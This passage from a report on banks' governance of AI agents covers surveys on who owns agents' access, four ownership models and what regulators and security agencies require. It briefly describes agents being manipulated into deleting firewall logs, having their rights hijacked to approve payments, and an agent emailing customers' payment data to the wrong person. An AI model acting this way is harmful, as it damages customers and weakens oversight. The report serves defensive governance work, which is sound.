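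In its letter, APRA asks firms for an inventory of both tooling and use cases, which could close some of the gaps between the bank's records. But it doesn't ask them to link the two lists, and without links the bank still couldn't see that the agent could use its email tool to send out data it gets for the refund job.

APRA wrote its detailed observations to help chief risk, technology and information security officers. That list does not include the business executives who own each use of AI, though APRA expects clear ownership and accountability throughout an AI system's life.

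The letter contains no counts of firms, only words such as "few" and "some", so it can't show how common each weakness is. Still, APRA examined the firms as their supervisor and has nothing to sell them. APRA added no new rules, but said it would take stronger supervisory action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

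### Which team owns agents' access

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran in January 2026. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

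One question was about which team is primarily responsible for how agents sign in and get access, and another was about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

| Answer | Responsible for agents' access | Responsible for unintended actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security or IT | 47% (security 28%, IT 19%) | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity team | 9% | – |
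| Business or product owner | – | 18% |
| Several teams together | – | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | – | 6% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Unsure | – | 15% |

On the first question, 77% of respondents named one of the four teams as primarily responsible for agents' access, and only 9% said there was no clear owner. Baron summarises the answers as "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access", which is true of the industry as a whole because different organisations choose different teams. Security's lead over development is uncertain, since it amounts to about 16 respondents.

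Security or IT controls access in 47% of organisations but is responsible for unintended actions in only 28%. If the same people answered the questions about access and responsibility, then in at least 19% of organisations security or IT decides what the agent can access, while someone else is responsible for its mistakes or responsibility is unclear. This may be reasonable, as a business owner should answer for a badly written reply. But the person responsible for a mistake may have had no say in the access that made it possible.

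Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke an agent's access if it misbehaved, and another 35% were moderately confident. About half (49%) said they would disable the identity the agent uses. However, 43% used shared accounts for agents, and disabling one of those would also stop whatever else relied on it. In addition, 63% said that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently, so teams may disagree about what they are trying to stop.

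An earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, from September and October 2025, found a different split, with 39% for security, 32% for IT and 13% for AI functions. Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity software, commissioned that survey. The two surveys offered different categories, so the lower figure for security in 2026 is not evidence that security teams are losing control of agents.

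### Why separate duties are worth keeping

Putting one team in charge of everything would close many of these gaps but also remove some useful checks. If the builders could grant their own agent access to transaction history, nobody else would have to ask whether it needed that access. In the Kiro outage at Amazon, no second person had to approve the tool's changes.

A second reviewer helps most when they have different information from the first. If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. If both read the same incomplete ticket, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the second reviewer may add almost nothing. This is another reason to show each approver all the differences from the baseline.

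Dividing responsibility also lets specialists make the decisions they understand, since few people could do more than one of these jobs well. An identity administrator knows which role includes the right to delete records, and a compliance officer knows what the bank must tell a customer whose complaint it rejects.

### Four ways to assign ownership

| Arrangement | What it improves | Main weakness |
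| --- | --- | --- |
| One accountable owner | Everyone knows whom to call | The owner may be unable to control the agent |
| A central platform team | One team can see, limit and stop many agents | It can't judge business results, and some agents run elsewhere |
| Shared rules with local owners | Thousands of agents don't all need a central decision | Local owners may apply the rules unevenly |
| Separate owners for purpose, platform and access | Decisions go to people who understand them | Nobody may be responsible for the combination |

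#### One accountable owner

Naming one person responsible for an agent makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

Risk and AI specialists from financial firms challenged this idea at a roundtable in New York in June 2026, which the trade publication Risk.net held with Cisco. According to *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, Risk.net's sponsored account of the event, they argued that a single owner is often one of the people "least able to control the outcome". For example, they said, a process that combines customers' identity data, fraud signals, product information and messages to clients may fail in a way that no single application or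 executive controls. They preferred defined duties for the people who build the agent, own the process, manage the technology and oversee risk.

Cisco sells networking and security products, and the article recommends the kind of technical controls such companies offer. It also doesn't name the participants. But their objection fits the complaints agent well, because the head of complaints, its most obvious owner, couldn't see or remove its access to transaction history.

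The participants also suggested linking each agent to an owner. A single owner could work if the bank gave that person the information and authority to do the job. Otherwise, the bank would mainly be deciding in advance whom to blame. The bank could, for example, require the owner's consent before anyone expanded the agent's access, and let the owner pause the agent at any time.

#### A central platform team

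DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, runs its agents through a central control layer that manages their identities, records what they do, enforces policies and includes kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. Employees can build personal and team agents, but these have no access to production systems. The bank builds all agents with that access in-house, under its normal software controls.

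In one process at the bank DBS, 70 to 80 agents prepare credit memos for large corporate customers, and a relationship manager checks the result. DBS limits how many steps a chain of agents may perform and puts checks between stages. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, said the technology for governing agents is advancing much more slowly than the agents themselves, so DBS doesn't yet let them act without human checks.

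A central team could have stopped the complaints agent with one switch. It might also have seen that the agent could read transactions and write its own emails. But it would not have known whether customers were getting good answers, and it could slow work down if it had to approve every change. Its administrators would need supervision too, because they could change or stop every agent on the platform.

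#### Shared rules with local owners

Microsoft's IT department lets employees and teams build agents under central rules. According to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, agents that only retrieve information need no separate review. Agents that can take actions and are meant for the company's catalogue need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews. The company deletes an employee's personal agents when that person leaves, while teams must periodically confirm that they are still responsible for theirs.

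New agents built by professional developers must meet the rules within 14 days of registration. Microsoft says agents tend to fall out of compliance when it introduces new policies, measures or deadlines. Each change to the central rules therefore creates work for local owners, and the central team must check whether they do it.

In slides from an April conference, Microsoft (2026) described who administers these agents. It began with five administrators who worked on agents part-time and met weekly. The group has since grown to include two full-time AI administrators and specialists in agent identities, data protection and threat detection. It covers agents with mailboxes, agents with files and agents built on laptops. Although Microsoft sells software for managing agents, it seems to have started with too narrow a team, and one slide is titled "How we built the AI Admin role - and what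 we missed".

Microsoft's general policy requires each agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, though it doesn't enforce this for the simplest agents. A second owner helps if the first leaves or is away. But two owners from the same business team might both be unable to see what the agent can access.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia also combines central and local oversight. iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* reports that the board holds the chief executive and his team directly accountable for managing AI risks. Two management committees oversee those risks, and business units have their own risk committees that can evaluate the AI models in their areas. Committees can set conditions for an agent, but someone must also be able to act if an incident occurs between meetings.

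#### Separate owners for purpose, platform and access

The consultancy Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one of the people involved accountable for the outcome. It also suggests a map of decision rights showing who can approve, pause or restrict the system, and whom they should consult.

Applying this to each use could give the complaints agent nine owners, three each for complaints, refunds and fault reports. They might all do their jobs and still miss that the agent could read transaction history and send it by external email. The bank would do better to name one technical owner and one access owner for the whole agent, and make each business owner responsible for one use.

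Getting these people to work together may take effort. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders from December 2025 to February 2026, and only 11% named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives. The question wasn't specifically about agents.

In SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), Dux Raymond Sy of the software company AvePoint proposes four named roles for each agent. An owner answers for its purpose and limits, a reviewer regularly checks samples of its work, an approver signs off risky actions, and an escalation lead can shut it down. The bank's 120 agents would need 480 assignments, or 12 per person if 40 people shared them equally. Every role would have a name beside it, but some of those people might never look at an agent until it failed.

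Named roles can also give someone responsibility without the power to act on it. *Unified Agent Governance*, an unofficial guide to Microsoft's directory, lists incident response among the duties of the business sponsor, who has no technical access. The sponsor may therefore need the technical owner's help during an incident.

JPMorganChase says it is building a broader form of named accountability into its controls for agents. Named people would answer for the system, its approved use, its controls and its important decisions or actions. The bank treats oversight as a separate task, which can include automated monitoring, sampling and approval steps. It also recommends keeping records of who authorised important actions, within what limits, and how that authority changed as agents passed work to each other. Those records would have shown that nobody approved the complaints agent's combined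 access. JPMorganChase was writing to a body preparing guidance for banks like itself, and it asked for flexibility in how firms apply these practices.

Iyer's proposal deals more directly with combinations. Besides component owners, a company would name owners for tool definitions, chains of actions and the boundaries between teams. One person at the bank would therefore answer for what happens when the refund and email jobs share an agent, even though each job already has an owner.

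### Making agents easier to stop than to expand

The bank could combine parts of these arrangements. The platform, identity and risk teams would all see the same list of differences before one owner for the whole agent approved each new baseline. The identity team would still grant permissions, so the owner couldn't both request and approve more access. The heads of complaints, payments and product quality would each be responsible for their own use of the agent.

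The rules for pausing the agent can be looser. If any of these people could pause it alone, the head of complaints wouldn't have to find the head of payments first. Restarting it or giving it more access would still take two people. Some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, and late refunds would inconvenience customers. Pausing an agent that screens payments for fraud could do more harm than the fault, so the bank would need staff or another system ready to take over.

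There is little evidence on which arrangement leads to fewer incidents, but the bank can test its own. Deloitte suggests measuring how long it takes to revoke an agent's access and rehearsing incidents such as unauthorised actions. In a drill, the bank could tell its teams that a test copy of the complaints agent is sending out customers' payments, then time each step. If disabling the agent's account takes four minutes but finding someone with authority to order it takes two hours, a faster kill switch would save little time.

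## What regulators and security agencies ask for

Regulators, security agencies and lawmakers have begun to set out what organisations should know about the AI they run. Some of their texts deal with agents directly and others with AI in general. Five questions help to show how much each would do for someone who has to account for an agent such as the bank's complaints agent:

1. Does the text call for a record of each use case, each system or each agent?
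2. Does it cover permissions, tools and skills?
3. Does it call for a history of changes?
4. Whom does it hold responsible?
5. Is it binding?

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them across the AI life cycle, manage the risks of other companies' AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

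The inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models" in the November 2025 draft could look very different depending on which of the three the bank lists. If the bank runs its 120 agents on one model, a list of models would have a single entry, which would not show what any agent can reach. A list of systems would have 120 entries, and a list of use cases would have more if some agents, like the complaints agent, do several jobs.

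The draft gave the board and senior management several duties, including identifying where the firm uses AI, assessing how much risk it carries and maintaining the inventory, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. They would have to make sure that someone filled in the entries, but would not have to do it themselves. Tan reports that the final guidelines also expect them to set the firm's risk appetite and policies.

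Permissions, tools and skills don't appear among the four main expectations. A careful firm would cover them when it assesses an agent's risks, but a firm could also describe an agent's purpose, rate its risk and name its owner without checking what the agent's account can do.

Firms remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). For example, when the publisher of the complaints agent's email tool added support for attachments, the bank would have been responsible for how its agent used them, even though nobody at the bank had made or approved the change.

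MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm commits no offence by departing from them. But MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk, so a supervised bank has a strong reason to comply.

### A year between the list and the controls

Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and the staff and systems needed to carry them out.

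This order may leave a gap in the records. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an earlier MAS review of how banks use AI, treated inventories as part of risk management systems and change management as part of development and deployment. If the guidelines make the same division, MAS will expect banks to list their agents a year before it expects them to control changes to those agents.

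A bank that waited until 2028 to record changes to its agents would have no reliable account of what they could do in 2027. It could avoid this by saving a snapshot of each agent's configuration when it first adds the agent to its inventory. This would take little work, and the configuration might be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

### Industry objections and the regulator's response

The trade association ASIFMA objected to the inventory's loose terms. It also argued that the draft's scope was too broad and its demands out of proportion for low-impact tools. MAS kept the broad scope. In a statement that Tan quotes, MAS said respondents had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. It said each firm should decide how best to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use.

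The final MAS guidelines give firms a 24-month transition period for Sections 5 and 6, up from the 12 months proposed in the draft. According to Mondaq, the draft already required only basic policies from firms that didn't use AI in an integrated way, and it let branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups use the parent's framework.

Proportionate checks save effort on a tool that summarises meetings, but they work only if the risk rating is current. The bank might reasonably have rated the complaints agent low-risk in month 0, long before it could leak payments. An agent rated low-risk gets fewer checks, so people are less likely to notice when its rating should rise.

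### What Singapore offers for agents in the meantime

Until MAS consults on further guidance for agents in 2027, firms can draw on two other publications, which it produced with the industry.

The first is a March 2026 toolkit that MAS developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes the toolkit's main part as a handbook of practical guidance, with case studies from the participating firms. The toolkit came out while MAS was still considering responses to the draft guidelines.

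The second, a white paper called "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime", proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action before an agent carries it out, to keep the agent within a set mandate and risk limits. Firms have tested the approach in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

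A checkpoint could have stopped the complaints agent from emailing details of one customer's payments to another customer, if the agent's mandate still allowed only the fixed acknowledgement. But the head of complaints had approved free-text replies. If the bank had updated the mandate to match, the checkpoint would have needed a separate rule about whose data an email may contain. The checkpoint's records, like a tool-call log, would also not show what else the agent could have done that day.

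### Joint guidance from six security agencies

The most detailed advice on agents' access is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The complaints agent reads customer records and for a time issued refunds, so its work would probably not count as low-risk and non-sensitive.

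The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give an invented example of each:

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure from the start | A support agent keeps relying on permission checks from when it started, which lets an attacker misuse customer accounts |
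| Behaviour | The agent does something its designers didn't intend, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents pass on invented results, and one then picks a malicious tool that compromises another agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

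The procurement example closely resembles the growth described in earlier sections. The organisation grants broad access to avoid friction and checks permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on the procurement agent. During the attack, the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

### The agencies' advice on records and access

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, secured with cryptographic keys, and an entry in a trusted registry that ties the identity to approved roles. The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. In the bank's earlier search for agents, this rule would have blocked R-31, a running program with a working account but no known code.

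The agencies also recommend a registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. With such a list, the complaints agent could not have used version 2.2 of its email tool until someone had looked at the new attachment feature. The agencies give no separate advice on skills. A skill downloaded from a public marketplace would presumably count as a third-party component, but one written by a colleague might not.

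For permissions, their advice covers most of the controls discussed so far:

- Give each agent the least access that its task requires.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.
- Log every change to identities and privileges, and audit regularly for drift.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to their logs.
- Require a human to approve any request to delete logs.

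The agencies advise organisations to keep earlier versions so that they can return an agent to a known good state, and to compare the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Together, these records could supply much of an agent's history, but the agencies don't say how long to keep them or ask organisations to combine them into a single dated record.

The advice is also aimed at different groups: mainly developers for the registry of agents, developers and vendors for the list of tools, and vendors and operators for the log of privilege changes. A bank that buys an agent might therefore have the log while its supplier has the list of tools.

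The agencies do warn against examining components one at a time, because risks often come from how they interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts with a harm and works back through the decisions and controls that could allow it. For the complaints agent, the harm would be one customer's payments reaching another customer. An analyst would trace the leak to the two decisions behind it, and could then ask whether the people making each decision know about the other decision.

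The agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors, but they don't specify which role should be responsible. They also advise organisations to use only components whose risks the owner fully understands and accepts. Few business owners could meet that standard alone. The head of complaints, for example, would have to understand an email tool's code. The agencies describe the material as general guidance, and it is not binding.

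### When a change creates new duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act is law, but its strictest duties apply to AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk. These purposes include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but generally not handling complaints. The Act would therefore impose few of those duties on the bank for its complaints agent, however much access the agent gained.

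For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between the provider, who develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 26 requires deployers to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk
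- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months

The requirement for authority addresses a problem at the bank, where the head of complaints could see bad replies but couldn't stop the agent. The logs would also still have existed when the customer complained, two months after the email. But event logs don't necessarily include permissions a system held and never used.

The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

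Suppose a company buys an agent that screens job applicants, then connects a tool that searches their social media. If the supplier hadn't planned for this and it made the system less accurate or harder to oversee, the company could become the provider. It would then need technical documentation and a new assessment. If an administrator only let the agent read another folder of applications, it would be much less clear whether the rule applied. The Act's definition depends on a change's effects, and there is no list of permissions or tools that count.

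A change of purpose can have the same result for a system that wasn't high-risk before. If the bank asked its complaints agent to judge customers' creditworthiness, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system. The two changes that led to the leak barely changed the agent's purpose, so this rule would probably not have applied to them.

Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes they made during the system's life. This would not cover permissions that a customer's administrator granted, so there could be no history of the access the system gained after purchase, even if the provider has a good history of the product.

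The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Guidance for US banks and for agents in Singapore

US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026, in a document known as SR 26-2. It covers the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses, but excludes generative and agentic AI. A fraud-scoring model might fall within the guidance, while an agent that uses its scores to block payments would not. Banks still have general duties to manage risk, but SR 26-2 does not give them a standard way to record what an agent can access.

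Singapore's other main text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, is voluntary and covers agents in every industry. It has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The first part comes closest to reach, because organisations are supposed to limit an agent's access to tools and systems before deploying it.

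The identity and delegation records that IMDA recommends would let the bank tell the complaints agent's work from an employee's. The bank would also need a history of permissions to show what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

IMDA expects the organisation to remain accountable and to divide duties among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. This division fits how large companies work, but they still have to decide who approves a combination of access that no single team requested.

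### Whether any text requires an agent's past reach

| Text | What the record covers | Permissions, tools and skills | History of changes | Who is responsible | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAS guidelines | "Use cases, systems or models" in the draft | Not among the four main expectations | Life cycle controls by October 2028 | Board and senior management; the firm also answers for third-party AI | No, but MAS can consider compliance in its supervision |
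| Joint agency guidance | Each agent and each third-party component | Detailed advice on permissions and tools; none specifically on skills | Logs of privilege changes; earlier versions | Risk owners that the organisation names | No |
| EU AI Act | Each high-risk system | Only where they affect compliance or purpose | Provider's record of its own changes; deployer's logs for six months | Provider and deployer | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
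| SR 26-2 | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | No |
| IMDA's framework | Each agent's identity | Limits on tools and access | Records of whose authority the agent used | The organisation, with duties divided among teams | No |

None of these texts expressly requires an organisation to show everything an agent could read, change or trigger on a past date. APRA's letter to Australian firms asks for an inventory of tooling and use cases, but that request doesn't extend to this information.

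The joint agency guidance comes closest. A bank that followed all of it would have a list of agents, approved tool versions and a log of privilege changes. To rebuild the complaints agent's state in month 8, it would also need the limits that applied in each connected system, the version of each skill and the contents of the agent's memory. If the agent had acted for signed-in employees, the bank would also need a history of their permissions.

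An organisation may also have to answer the question after an incident because of other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to document the facts of a personal data breach, its effects and the steps taken in response. The regulation doesn't mention agents, but the bank would need its change record to work out which customers the leak might have affected.
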